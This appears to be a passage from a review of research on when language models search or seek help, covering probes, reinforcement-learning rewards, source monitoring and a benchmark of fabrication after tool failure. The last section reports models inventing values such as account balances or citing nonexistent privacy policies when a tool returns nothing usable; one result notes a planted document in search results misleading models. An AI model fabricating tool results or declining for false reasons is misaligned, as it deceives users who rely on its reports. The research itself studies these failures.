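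To improve the choices, the researchers trained a small classifier on each open model's final-layer activations to predict whether the model needed help. The software then ran searches for the questions with the highest predicted need. With searches allowed on 40% of the names, this raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 0.77 to 0.79. Part of the gain may come from an uneven comparison, because the classifier ranked all the questions before any searches were run, while the model's own policy used the allowed searches on the first questions for which it requested one.

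The classifier didn't always help. On 500 questions from real users, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.57 when it decided for itself when to search and 0.50 when the classifier decided, which also led to nearly twice as many searches. Classifiers trained to predict whether search would improve an answer were even less reliable, because that depends on what the search engine returns and how well the model uses it, and the model's activations before the search contain little information about either.

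A comparison by Wu and colleagues helps show whether such classifiers detect what the model knows or just how hard the question is. They trained a separate language model to predict from the question alone whether a search was needed. With about 350 searches on the main task, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.71 using these predictions and 0.78 using the classifier on its own activations. Searching for 350 names at random would also have scored about 0.71. The activations therefore held useful information that the separate model did not get from the question, though 500 training examples may have been too few for it to learn much.

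### Recognising a need and acting on it

A model can make a bad choice because it misjudges its memory (a failure of monitoring, in Nelson and Narens's terms) or because it judges correctly but doesn't act on the judgment (a failure of control). In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in four small open models.

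The researchers gave the models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to catch models repeating common falsehoods. Each model first answered every question ten times without tools. If it got any attempt wrong, the researchers counted it as needing a tool for that question. They then gave it a calculator for the arithmetic and a search tool for TruthfulQA, and recorded whether it used them.

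On 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems, the models either used a calculator they didn't need or failed to use one they did need. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38% of all problems, while Llama 3.2 3B needed it but didn't use it on 39%. The table shows the results on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Questions where it needed search | Searched when it needed to | Searched when it didn't need to | Total mismatch |
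|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27% | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

All four models searched more often when they needed to, but the difference was small for Qwen3-4B. Each would have had a lower mismatch by never searching, since it would then have made the wrong choice only on the questions in the first column of figures. That doesn't make never searching a good policy, because the mismatch figure gives equal weight to wasted and missed searches, and a wasted search usually does far less harm than a wrong answer.

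The definition of need is also strict. A model that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten still counts as needing help, which makes sense only when errors are serious and search is reliable. The measured need also depends on the number of attempts. The models needed search on an average of 22.5% of TruthfulQA questions with five attempts and 31.4% with fifteen. The researchers did not check whether search would have supplied the right answer.

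To find where a model's decisions about tool use went wrong, Cheng and colleagues trained two linear probes on its activations, one to predict whether it needed a tool and the other whether it would use one. Both worked well on arithmetic, but the probe for need was weaker on TruthfulQA, perhaps because a question about an obscure fact may not look hard the way a long sum does.

Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. If the model used its own signal of need to decide, the two directions would probably be similar. They partly matched in the middle layers of some models, but were almost at right angles in the late layers at the last token, just before the model chose its next word. The same was true of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. In most of the mismatches the researchers traced, the probe correctly identified the need, but the model acted against it. They call this a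 knowing-doing gap and conclude that the main fault is the model's failure to act on what it recognizes.

Their attempted fix suggests this conclusion is too strong for factual questions. They had the software force a tool call when the probe predicted the model needed one and block it otherwise, then tested the models on new questions.

| Model and questions | Mismatch before | Mismatch after |
|---|---|---|
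| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% |

Because the software always followed the probe's output, every remaining mismatch was the probe's error. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the probe was wrong about a fifth of the time, while never searching would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. So recognition of when to search was itself poor on these questions, though much better on arithmetic.

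The success of the probe for need also doesn't show that the model uses that signal. The evidence is stronger for the probe that predicts action, because pushing the activations along that probe's direction reversed 66% to 100% of the wrong decisions. The researchers didn't run this test on the direction for need.

Asking the models whether a tool was necessary worked worse than reading their activations. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the answers had a correlation of at most 0.23 with measured need, and Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question. Compared with simply giving the models the task, asking first also changed whether they used the tool on 18% to 49% of questions. Tests that ask a model about its knowledge before letting it act may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves when it isn't asked.

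### Questions about yesterday's news

Deciding whether to search is easier when the answer clearly could not have been in the training text. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed was after the models' training had ended. They added 200 general-knowledge questions that the models could answer from memory with at least 98.5% accuracy. Every question included "not enough information" as an option. They tested five commercial products from 2024 and 2025, with and without the makers' own search tools.

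GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and none of the general ones. It correctly answered 38 of the 39 news questions it searched on. On the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and answered wrongly 20 times.

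Mistral Small is the clearest example here of a model detecting a gap in its knowledge without searching to fill it. With search turned off, it declined 43% of the news questions and almost none of the general ones, so it wasn't declining at random. Under this section's rule, it should search for nearly all the questions it declined, because its searches almost always worked. However, its instructions told it to search only for current information or obscure facts that it didn't know, and it may have applied them narrowly.

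The wording of the questions also influenced whether the models searched. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with one of the 200 general questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 98% to 99% of the news questions with such a cue, and 77% to 82% of those without. Mistral Small searched for 34% of those with a cue and 2% of those without. The cues can't explain the whole gap between news and general questions, since the two better models still searched far more for news without a cue than for general knowledge. But a question can be recognizable as news even to someone who knows nothing about its subject, such as one about the price of a metal in New Delhi on a particular day.

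The measurements are unreliable for two of the five products. The software recorded a search by Gemini 2.5 Flash on every question, whether or not it had made one, and the researchers never confirmed that their method detected Claude 3.5 Haiku's searches correctly. GPT-5 mini didn't receive the instruction that discouraged searching, so its results aren't strictly comparable with Mistral's. The test also leaves out the hardest decisions, which involve facts that a model might or might not remember, such as an obscure birthday. It shows only that some products can distinguish textbook knowledge from recent news.

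### Paying for help that can only lose points

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take the price of help into account at all. It replaced the search engine with an expert and stated the expert's accuracy and price in the prompt. Seven open models answered 2,291 four-option exam questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy, fixed fee and waiting cost. A right answer earned one point whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong one earned nothing. The model was charged for using the expert even if the expert was wrong.

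With no penalty for errors, the rule at the start of this section simplifies to asking for help when the model's confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the total cost. The researchers estimated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the four options in a separate prompt, then rescaled those probabilities so they were well calibrated.

With a waiting penalty of 0.8 points, a model following the rule would never ask. Asking even an expert who is right 95% of the time then earns only 0.15 points on average, while picking an option at random earns 0.25. The seven models asked in 20.3% to 96.2% of cases. Asking could sometimes have raised a model's score, because a right answer from the expert could earn up to 0.2 points and a wrong answer from the model earned none. With a penalty of 1.5 points, asking could never do so, because a right answer from the expert scored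 −0.5 at best, less than the zero for a wrong answer from the model. The models still asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases.

All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but they mostly failed to use information about the expert. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a 4.3-point fall to a 5.6-point rise. Adding a small penalty for waiting should have reduced asking, yet four of the models asked 12 to 14 percentage points more often. Even a statement that the expert would reply after zero seconds, with no points at stake, increased asking in five models, by up to 23 percentage points. The models may have reacted more to the mention of a consultation than to its terms.

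In a separate test without exam questions, all seven models nearly always picked the larger of two numbers. But when they had to choose the better action from the stated accuracies and cost, they were right only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving them the expected score of each action raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. However, in three models tested on real school science questions, adding the scores to the prompt made their own answers less accurate, by 5.6 to 35.6 points in one version of the test.

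The researchers had turned off the models' written reasoning and read each decision from the first token, so the models couldn't write out the calculation. This probably explains part of the failure. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a puzzle in which one of several boxes held a prize, and told it the probability for each box and the cost of checking one. With reasoning turned on, it could follow the best policy. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied a similar choice between acting and passing a decision on, in tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. They found that prompting helped mainly the reasoning models. Models also differed greatly in how they weighed errors against passing decisions on, and a model's size didn't predict its threshold for doing so.

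You et al. chose their seven models partly because those models asked for help sometimes but not always when it was free, so they aren't a random sample. But asking for help even when it guaranteed a loss was also common in a wider test of 46 models, including recent commercial ones. Of these, 28 clearly did so more than 5% of the time, and 16 did so more than half the time, though some models largely avoided it.

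After fine-tuning, three of the models lost 59% to 87% fewer points through bad choices. They also became less consistent, as they were more likely to choose differently when the accuracy of help and the penalty for using it changed but its expected score stayed the same.

The researchers also had ordinary software make the decision instead of the model. Eight small models answered 2,000 trivia questions, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the expert, and the software applied the rule to choose between the two answers. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own decisions. But the software did just as well when it ignored the model's confidence in each answer and used only the model's average accuracy. In 7 of the 18 pricing conditions, the price alone determined the choice, so confidence could make no difference. In the rest, the confidence scores evidently didn't separate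 right answers from wrong ones well enough to improve on using average accuracy.

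## Training a model to search only when its memory falls short

Software that decides when to search is only as reliable as the confidence scores it uses. Developers can instead train the model to make the decision, by having it attempt thousands of questions and rewarding the successful attempts. The hard part is designing a reward that teaches the model to recognize when its memory is enough, rather than just to search more or less often.

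### Early triggers for search

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) used a search trigger that needs no information from the model. They found that models recall facts about popular subjects much better than facts about rarely mentioned ones, and that retrieved text can lead a model to give a wrong answer when its memory was correct. Their software therefore searched only when a subject's Wikipedia page had few views. Page views are a crude guide, since a model can recall many facts about a famous painter but not his birth date.

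FLARE (2023) used the model's own probabilities to decide when to search. The model drafts its next sentence, and if any token has a low probability, the software searches and the model rewrites the sentence. Self-RAG (2024) fine-tuned the model to write special tokens, one of which requests a search. The training labels came originally from GPT-4, so the labels for when a search would help may not reflect what a smaller model remembers.

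Much of this training now uses reinforcement learning. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes it as a primary way to teach models to balance success against the resources their tools use, and *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a separate approach. Reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers, not examples of good searching. Two early versions, Search-R1 and *ReSearch* (2025), appeared in the same month.

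### Learning to search from the final answer

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each attempt at a question goes as follows:

1. The model receives the question, with an instruction to reason first and to search if it lacks some knowledge. The instruction allows it to "search as many times as you want", though the software sets a limit.
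2. The model writes out its reasoning. To search, it writes a query between two markers.
3. The software pauses the model, looks up the query in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds the three best-matching passages to the text.
4. The model reasons about the passages, then either searches again or writes a final answer.
5. A program compares the final answer with the reference answer. A match earns one point and anything else earns nothing.

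Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of successful attempts, including the queries. It skips the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them. When Jin and colleagues included the passages in training, the 7B model's average accuracy on seven sets of questions fell from 43% to 34%.

The method teaches models to use a search engine. The 7B model scored 43%, compared with 30% for a model given passages from a single automatic search and 28% for one trained similarly without search.

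But the reward does not encourage the model to rely on memory. A right answer earns one point whether the model remembered it or searched four times, so the penalty for searching in the decision rule is zero. Training then favours search wherever it is even slightly more reliable than memory. If both are always right, every attempt earns one point and training favours neither.

The number of searches rose during training. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested the released 7B model and found that it searched on every question, including the 28% it could have answered from memory.

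### A discount for surplus searches

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, tried to fix this with a method called OTC, short for Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization. A wrong answer still earns nothing. A right answer earns less than a full point if the model searched more than it had to. When memory would have been enough, a right answer after $m$ searches earns

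$$R = \cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the maximum number of searches. With a limit of five, one needless search still earns $\cos(\pi/7)$, or about 0.90. Two earn 0.77 and five earn 0.50.

The discount multiplies the point awarded for a right answer. When Wang and colleagues added a separate bonus for using few searches, the model searched less and answered wrongly but still received the bonus.

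No one knows in advance how many searches a question needs. The version of OTC built on GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question, uses the fewest searches in any correct attempt so far. If that number is $n$ and is at least one, the reward for a right answer simplifies to

$$R = \sin\left(\frac{m\pi}{m + n}\right)$$

This equals 1 when $m = n$. The PPO version doesn't keep this record and applies the first formula to every question, including those the model can't answer from memory.

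OTC with PPO cut the 7B model's searches on Natural Questions from 3.28 per question to 1.04, while accuracy barely changed (44.9% to 44.6%). The 3B model averaged 1.01 to 1.05 searches per question on all seven datasets, although some ask for a single fact and others require several. It seems to have learned to search once regardless of the question, which lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions from 40% to 36%.

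The size of the discount helps explain this habit. Wang and colleagues used a limit of four in their search experiments, so with PPO a right answer earned 0.87 after one search and 0.71 after two. Suppose a model is right 25% of the time from memory and 40% after one search. Searching once on every question earns 0.35 on average, and never searching earns 0.25. A second search increases the average reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 22% in relative terms. A model that can't tell which answers it remembers therefore does best by always searching once, and it can learn to drop its extra searches without learning anything about its memory.

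The GRPO version can get stuck for another reason. Suppose a model searches in 95% of its attempts at a question, and its memory is right half the time. In a group of five attempts, there is an 88% chance that the model never answers correctly without searching. The record then stays at one search, and searching once earns the full point. Repeated training on the same question gives the model more chances to lower the record, but only if it sometimes tries to answer without searching.

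Models don't always learn to search exactly once per question. The 7B model trained with GRPO averaged 0.43 searches per question on TriviaQA, so it answered at least 57% of the questions without searching. Its accuracy was 60%, compared with 58% for the same model trained with the Search-R1 reward. However, Wang and colleagues' main measure of efficiency, right answers per search, doesn't show whether a model skips only the searches it doesn't need. Suppose a model searches 100 times and gets 50 answers right. If it skips half the searches at random and gets only 40 right, the measure still rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

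### AdaSearch: judging first, then answering

In AdaSearch, Lin and colleagues separated deciding whether to search from answering. In the first stage, the model practises answering each question from memory and with search. A right answer earns one point either way. Training compares memory attempts only with other memory attempts, so the better results from search don't reduce the model's practice at recall.

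In the second stage, the model answers each question several times from memory. If at least half of the answers are right, the correct judgment is "yes, my knowledge is sufficient"; otherwise it is "no". The model reasons about the question, gives its judgment and earns a point if the judgment is correct. After training, the model makes this judgment first, and the software then prompts it either to answer from memory or to search.

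The table compares AdaSearch with other rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over seven question sets. The "flat charge", a simpler version of OTC's idea, takes 0.05 points off a right answer for each search. The "label bonus" adds half a point when the decision to search or not matches the model's closed-book results from before training. IKEA, an earlier method, gives a bonus for right answers with few searches and a smaller bonus for wrong answers if the model searched. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct search decisions on questions the model could answer from memory and the share on questions it couldn't. Always searching and never searching both score 50%.

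| Reward | Right answers | Searches per question | Right when relying on memory | Balanced accuracy of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 1.64 | (almost never did) | 50.0% |
| Flat charge | 33.2% | 0.77 | 36.1% | 69.7% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 0.88 | 45.0% | 70.3% |
| Label bonus | 34.1% | 1.00 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 | 45.1% | 76.3% |

AdaSearch made the best decisions and used 34% fewer searches than Search-R1, but lost about two percentage points of accuracy. The flat penalty for searching reduced searches further but lost about five points, because the model often relied on memory that wasn't good enough. Searching less also left AdaSearch less exposed to bad sources. When Lin and colleagues planted a harmful document in the search results, it misled AdaSearch in 77% of cases and Search-R1 in 92%.

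The fourth column is less encouraging because when AdaSearch judged its memory sufficient, it was wrong more than half the time, except on Llama 3.2 3B, where it was right 53% of the time. The training questions may be part of the problem. Lin and colleagues chose them so that half were easy for the original model and half were hard. Models of this size can answer only about a quarter of the test questions from memory, so a model trained on an even mix would judge its memory sufficient too often.

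A stricter label makes the model more cautious. When Lin and colleagues required 90% of the closed-book answers to be right instead of 50%, the share of the model's "yes" judgments that were correct rose from 45% to 56%. But the model recognized only 41% of the questions it could answer, down from 69%. Total accuracy rose by less than a percentage point.

AdaSearch also decides just once whether to search, before it tries to recall anything. In Koriat's account, people keep adjusting their feeling of knowing as fragments come to mind. An AdaSearch model that has chosen to rely on memory can't switch to searching when it recalls nothing convincing.

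### CARL: credit for each part of an attempt

Search-R1 rewards the result of an attempt as a whole, which makes it hard to tell which search helped. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) addresses this with Competence-Aware Reinforcement Learning (CARL), which divides an attempt into segments. In the first, the model reasons and requests a search. In the second, it writes a short summary of the results, which replaces their original text. The model can repeat these two steps before giving its answer in the last segment.

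A part of the model called the critic estimates the chance that the attempt will end in a right answer, using the text so far. Each segment earns credit equal to the change in this estimate, and the last one earns the actual result minus the estimate just before it:

$$A_k = V_{k+1} - V_k, \qquad A_{\text{last}} = R - V_{\text{last}}$$

Suppose the estimate starts at 0.30 and rises to 0.60 when a search returns a useful passage. The model then leaves an important date out of its summary, and the estimate falls to 0.45, but the model still answers correctly. The credit is +0.30 for the search, −0.15 for the summary and +0.55 for the answer. These add up to 0.70, the difference between the result (1) and the first estimate (0.30). Training can therefore encourage the search and discourage the poor summary, even though both were part of a successful attempt.

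If the model can already answer correctly from memory, the estimate starts high and a search hardly changes it, so the search earns almost no credit. CARL discourages a search only when it makes a right answer less likely, for instance because the results distract the model. It has no separate penalty for searching.

The critic needs some training before it can guide the model. Kumar and colleagues have the original model try each question five times without tools, and count the question as within the model's memory if any attempt is right. They then collect attempts with and without tools on both kinds of question, and train the critic to predict which attempts succeed. The table compares the results for Qwen2.5-7B with those for a Search-R1 model that had the same preparation.

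| Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | CARL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, average of three sets | 35.5% | 42.2% |
| Searches per question, HotpotQA | 1.91 | 1.57 |
| Searches per question, 2WikiMQA | 1.84 | 1.21 |
| Searches per question, MuSiQue | 3.48 | 3.28 |
| Searched when memory could not answer | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Searched when memory could answer | 82.6% | 38.6% |
| Right answers when memory could answer | 77.2% | 87.0% |

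CARL saved few searches on MuSiQue, where the questions combine several facts and the model could answer only 7% from memory. Elsewhere, it decided when to search much better than Search-R1 did. If answering without a search counts as saying "I know", the last rows on searching give a d′ of about 2.3 for CARL and about 0.7 for Search-R1.

CARL differs from Search-R1 in how it assigns credit and also in that it summarizes the search results. To test the effect of credit assignment alone, Kumar and colleagues kept everything else in the 3B version the same and scored each segment against the final result. Average accuracy on five sets fell from 48.0% to 40.9%. This shows that crediting segments separately improves answers, though the test didn't measure its effect on the decision to search.

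Kumar and colleagues also argue that the critic learns the limits of the model's knowledge. Its first estimate distinguishes between questions the model can answer from memory and those it can't, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the 7B model and 0.85 for the 3B model. But these figures pool five very different question sets. The 7B model could answer 97% of the school mathematics problems without tools, but only 9% of the financial questions. Based on the reported shares, a predictor given only the set each question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.87 for the 7B model and about 0.89 for the 3B model, which is better than the critic's result for the 3B model.

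The model's choices of when to search are stronger evidence. On the three sets of factual questions, CARL's 3B model searched less when its memory was more reliable. It searched on 50% of the questions it had answered correctly at least once in five closed-book attempts, but still searched on 34% of those it had answered correctly all five times. Search-R1 searched on about 85% of both groups.

### Taking the tools away

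Training a model to search could weaken its ability to answer without help. Kumar and colleagues tested this by removing the tools from the CARL models and comparing them with the original models. The 7B model's score changed from 74.2% to 74.3% on MMLU, a broad exam, and from 58.7% to 58.5% on TruthfulQA. The 3B model's scores were just as stable.

These tests measured accuracy, not whether the models could tell which of their answers were wrong. MMLU and this version of TruthfulQA are also multiple-choice, so they show little about whether a model would admit ignorance when it can't search.

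In another test, Kumar and colleagues forced the models to use a tool on 200 questions they could answer from memory, then replaced the results with useless text.

| What the tool returned | Right answers, 7B | Right answers, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Nothing | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| A passage about something else | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Garbled text | 78.0% | 69.5% |

The models mostly fell back on memory, and an empty result did less harm than an irrelevant passage. But the models had a fair chance of answering each question from memory. The harder case is when a model can't answer from memory and the search finds nothing, so it should respond "I don't know".

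Kumar and colleagues report that CARL gave a confident wrong answer to only 9% of 200 questions beyond the 7B model's memory. This is hard to reconcile with its accuracy of 30% to 48% on the sets those questions came from. The model would have to decline to answer often to be wrong so rarely, but it gets no reward for declining.

### Where each method gets the knowledge boundary

All four methods need questions with known answers, but they use different information about what the model already knows.

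| Method | What training uses to find the boundary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Nothing | Searches even when memory is enough |
| OTC with PPO | Nothing, but every search lowers the reward | Can learn a fixed number of searches |
| OTC with GRPO | The fewest searches in a correct attempt so far | Learns nothing if the model never tries memory |
| AdaSearch | A yes-or-no label from closed-book answers | Often trusts memory that is wrong |
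| CARL | Five closed-book attempts to prepare the critic, then the results of later attempts | Depends on a well-prepared critic |

Labels from closed-book attempts, like a probe's labels, can go out of date as the model trains, so Lin and colleagues label their questions after the first stage of training. They suspect the label bonus did worse partly because its labels came from the original model. CARL's critic keeps learning alongside the model, so it can adjust as the model improves.

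Preparing that critic for the 7B model took about 420 hours on a high-end graphics processor, roughly as much computing as the main training. Without it, CARL's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 47.9% to 39.2%, below the 42.8% of the prepared Search-R1 model. AdaSearch requires less preparation, and even one closed-book answer per question gave useful labels.

AdaSearch's labels also record only whether memory is good enough, not whether a search would help, so the model learns to search for anything it doesn't know, including things the search engine can't find. CARL's critic estimates the chance of success with the tools available, which is closer to what the model needs to know when deciding whether to search. But this estimate depends on the search engine as well as the model's memory. Replacing the basic search engine with a commercial one raised CARL's accuracy on MuSiQue from 30% to 45%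 without further training. A critic trained with the basic engine would probably underestimate how much a search with the better one could help.

None of the four rewards gives credit for saying "I don't know" or for accurate confidence, and search training can leave a model overconfident. MASH, a related method, uses the same kind of training to produce a form of abstention. It treats a search request as a sign that the model would decline to answer without search.

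## Keeping track of where a claim came from

Once a model can search, its answers can mix what it remembers with what it has just read. If it writes that Mohammed Racim was born on 24 June 1896, it may have learned the date in training, copied it from the user's message, found it in a search result or made it up. The sentence looks the same in all four cases, but a careful reader would trust it differently in each. A model shows tool-grounded honesty if its claims match what its tools returned and it admits when they returned nothing useful. To do this reliably, it has to distinguish what the tools returned from everything else it might write.

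### How people work out where a memory came from

Psychologists call the same ability in people source monitoring. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out a theory of reality monitoring, the part of source monitoring that separates real events from imagined ones. In 1993 Johnson and two other colleagues published a broader theory that covered every kind of source. People fill gaps in what they see and hear with general knowledge, and Johnson recalled in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that the work began when she wondered what keeps them from making everything up.

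*Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes the theory's central claim that memories carry no label giving their source. People infer the source from clues, much as they infer whether they know an answer. A memory full of sights, sounds and places probably came from a real event, while remembering the effort of thinking something up suggests that the person produced it themselves. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio. People also consider plausibility. They may doubt a memory that conflicts with another witness's account, or trust a memory of a trip more when they find the train ticket.

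These clues mislead people when something imagined resembles something real. People who imagine words in another speaker's voice are more likely to claim later that they heard that speaker say them. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people more often claimed to have seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled one they had seen. These errors increased with the number of similar objects they had seen.

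Garrison and colleagues tested 45 people with familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". People saw or heard either the whole pair or only the first word, in which case they had to supply the second themselves. Later they were shown the first word again and judged whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it or never come across the pair. After a correction for guessing, they recognized 90% of the pairs they had completed and 83% of those they had seen or heard in full. They judged the source more accurately if they had spoken the pair aloud than if they had only thought it. When they got the source wrong, they tended to believe they had perceived a word that they had in fact supplied, which psychologists call the "it had to be you" effect. One explanation is that people expect to remember the effort of producing something, so when they don't remember any, they credit someone else.

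In the opposite and best-known error, people mistake someone else's idea for their own. In a 1989 experiment by Brown and Murphy, groups of four students took turns naming members of categories, then tried to list only their own contributions. According to a textbook passage quoted by The Marginalian (2014), 75% of the students included at least one item that wasn't theirs, nearly always another student's. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people also plagiarized from a "computer partner" in word puzzles.

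Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy made people list as many items as they had originally produced, so some of the errors were probably guesses. They also thought the usual method was one-sided, because it could detect stolen ideas but not ideas given away. In one of their experiments, pairs of people took turns naming items from categories such as fruits and sports, and later listed everything they could recall under "own answers" or "partner's answers".

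| | Own ideas credited to the partner | Partner's ideas claimed as own |
|---|---|---|
| After one day | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| After one week | 17.2% | 22.1% |

Only 19 people completed the experiment. The increase over the week was statistically significant, but the difference between the two columns was not. When Hollins and colleagues asked other people to list only their partner's ideas, the share that came from the wrong person was about twice as large as when people listed their own. People recall their own ideas more easily, so they have more of them to misattribute to their partner.

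### Six models and a list of word pairs

A language model starts with an advantage over these people. Each time it replies, it receives the conversation so far, with markers that show who wrote each part. These markers identify the source of text in the conversation, but not of facts in the model's weights.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, July 2026) tested whether models make good use of those labels. It adapted the word-pair task for six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. The model either received both words and had to copy the second, or received only the first and had to produce a second. It then judged whether the second word had come from outside or from itself, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

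In the first experiment, the models judged each word in the same reply or within a few turns. They correctly identified every word they had produced, but their accuracy on the words they had received varied. Llama 3.3 70B got 94% of these right in one reply and 100% over four turns, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma got only 48% right over four turns.

The perfect score for the models' own words is less impressive because most of the models tended to label words as their own. Many of their errors also began with miscopying. In single replies, the small Gemma model failed to copy the word it was given 63% of the time. If it wrote a different word, "I produced this" is arguably the right answer. Miscopying doesn't explain all the errors, though. Over four turns, the same model miscopied only 10% of the words, but it correctly judged the source of just 54% of those it had copied correctly.

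The second experiment was closer to the tests with people. The model went through 10 or 20 pairs, half of each kind, before judging any of them. In half of the conversations, it also received feedback after each step on whether it had been right.

| After the whole list | Words it received | Words it produced | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
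| All conversations | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

The advantage had reversed, and words from outside were now easier to attribute correctly. Ranjan and colleagues see this as consistent with the human theory, in which outside events leave richer traces. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the change from the first experiment was, for most of these models, largely a change in which answer they favoured. A model that attributed every word to the user would score 100% on the user's words, 0% on its own and 50% on average, and most of the models were close to that average. Without feedback, their d′ for telling the two kinds of word apart was about zero. One Gemma model attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations.

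Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring a d′ of 2.0 with ten pairs and 1.6 with twenty. A judge with a d′ of 2.0 and no preference for either answer would be right about 84% of the time. Size alone doesn't explain this result, because Llama 4 has more total parameters and did no better than the smaller models on several measures.

Feedback improved the models' judgments about their own words about as much as it worsened their judgments about words they had received. It made the small Gemma model worse than chance, with a d′ of −0.95, as if it had learned the rule backwards. Llama 3.3 became slightly better at judging the source of ten pairs, but less confident when it was right than when it was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.34. The AUROC was low mostly because the model's average confidence differed between the two kinds of word, since among the words it had received, its confidence became a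 better guide to whether it was right. Across all the models, average confidence after right and wrong judgments differed by a thousandth of a point on the six-point scale.

People also tend to credit their own words to an outside source. In an earlier study with similar word pairs, they felt equally sure of their right and wrong judgments about words they had imagined. But their judgments were well above chance, and people learn more from feedback than the models do. In *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2024), feedback on accuracy improved people's judgments of both source and confidence for imagined items. Related words encourage false memories in people but helped the models copy what they had received.

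The larger difference is the cause of the errors. People in these experiments have to reconstruct the source because they never stored it. The models could look back at the turn in which the word first appeared, so their errors are closer to misreading than to forgetting. This distinction is less clear if any conversation outgrew the length limit, which Ranjan and colleagues left at the software's default, because the model may then have lost the turns it needed. All six models are also well behind today's best, and the researchers used the most predictable setting for generating text. The results are therefore better evidence that the format of a conversation matters than of how well current models perform.

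### Reporting values that a tool never returned

Confusing two words in a list does little harm, but attributing a made-up value to a bank's records can do more. In September 2026, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues built a test of 1,024 cases where a model could make this second mistake (*Fabrication After Tool Failure*). Each question asks for a value that exists only in a fictional internal system, such as an account balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin result. The software forces the model to call the right tool, and the tool always returns something unusable. Because the accounts and patients are invented, the model can't know the value from training.

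The researchers counted a reply as dishonest, regardless of intent, if it gave a value without a warning or declined for a false reason, such as a nonexistent privacy policy. Their main analysis covered the 688 questions the tool was designed to answer, with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to base its answers on the tool's result. Of its replies, 14.1% were dishonest, nearly all because they gave a value without a warning. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported its own failure.

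| What the tool returned | Status shown to the model | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| Data cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| Nothing | OK | 8.1% |
| Data without the field it needed | OK | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Garbled value | OK | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |

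Each row covers 86 replies, so the model made no false report in 172 cases with an error message. Sethi and colleagues conclude that models fabricate largely because they are asked to infer a failure that isn't stated in their input. This explanation is fair for an out-of-date value with no date on it, but harder to accept for "[REDACTED]", which a human clerk would recognize as a missing value.

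The worst figure includes both replies that invented a balance and replies that passed on the placeholder as if it were the balance. Customers will probably realize that something went wrong if they read that their balance is "[REDACTED]", but not if they read that it is $4,182.30.

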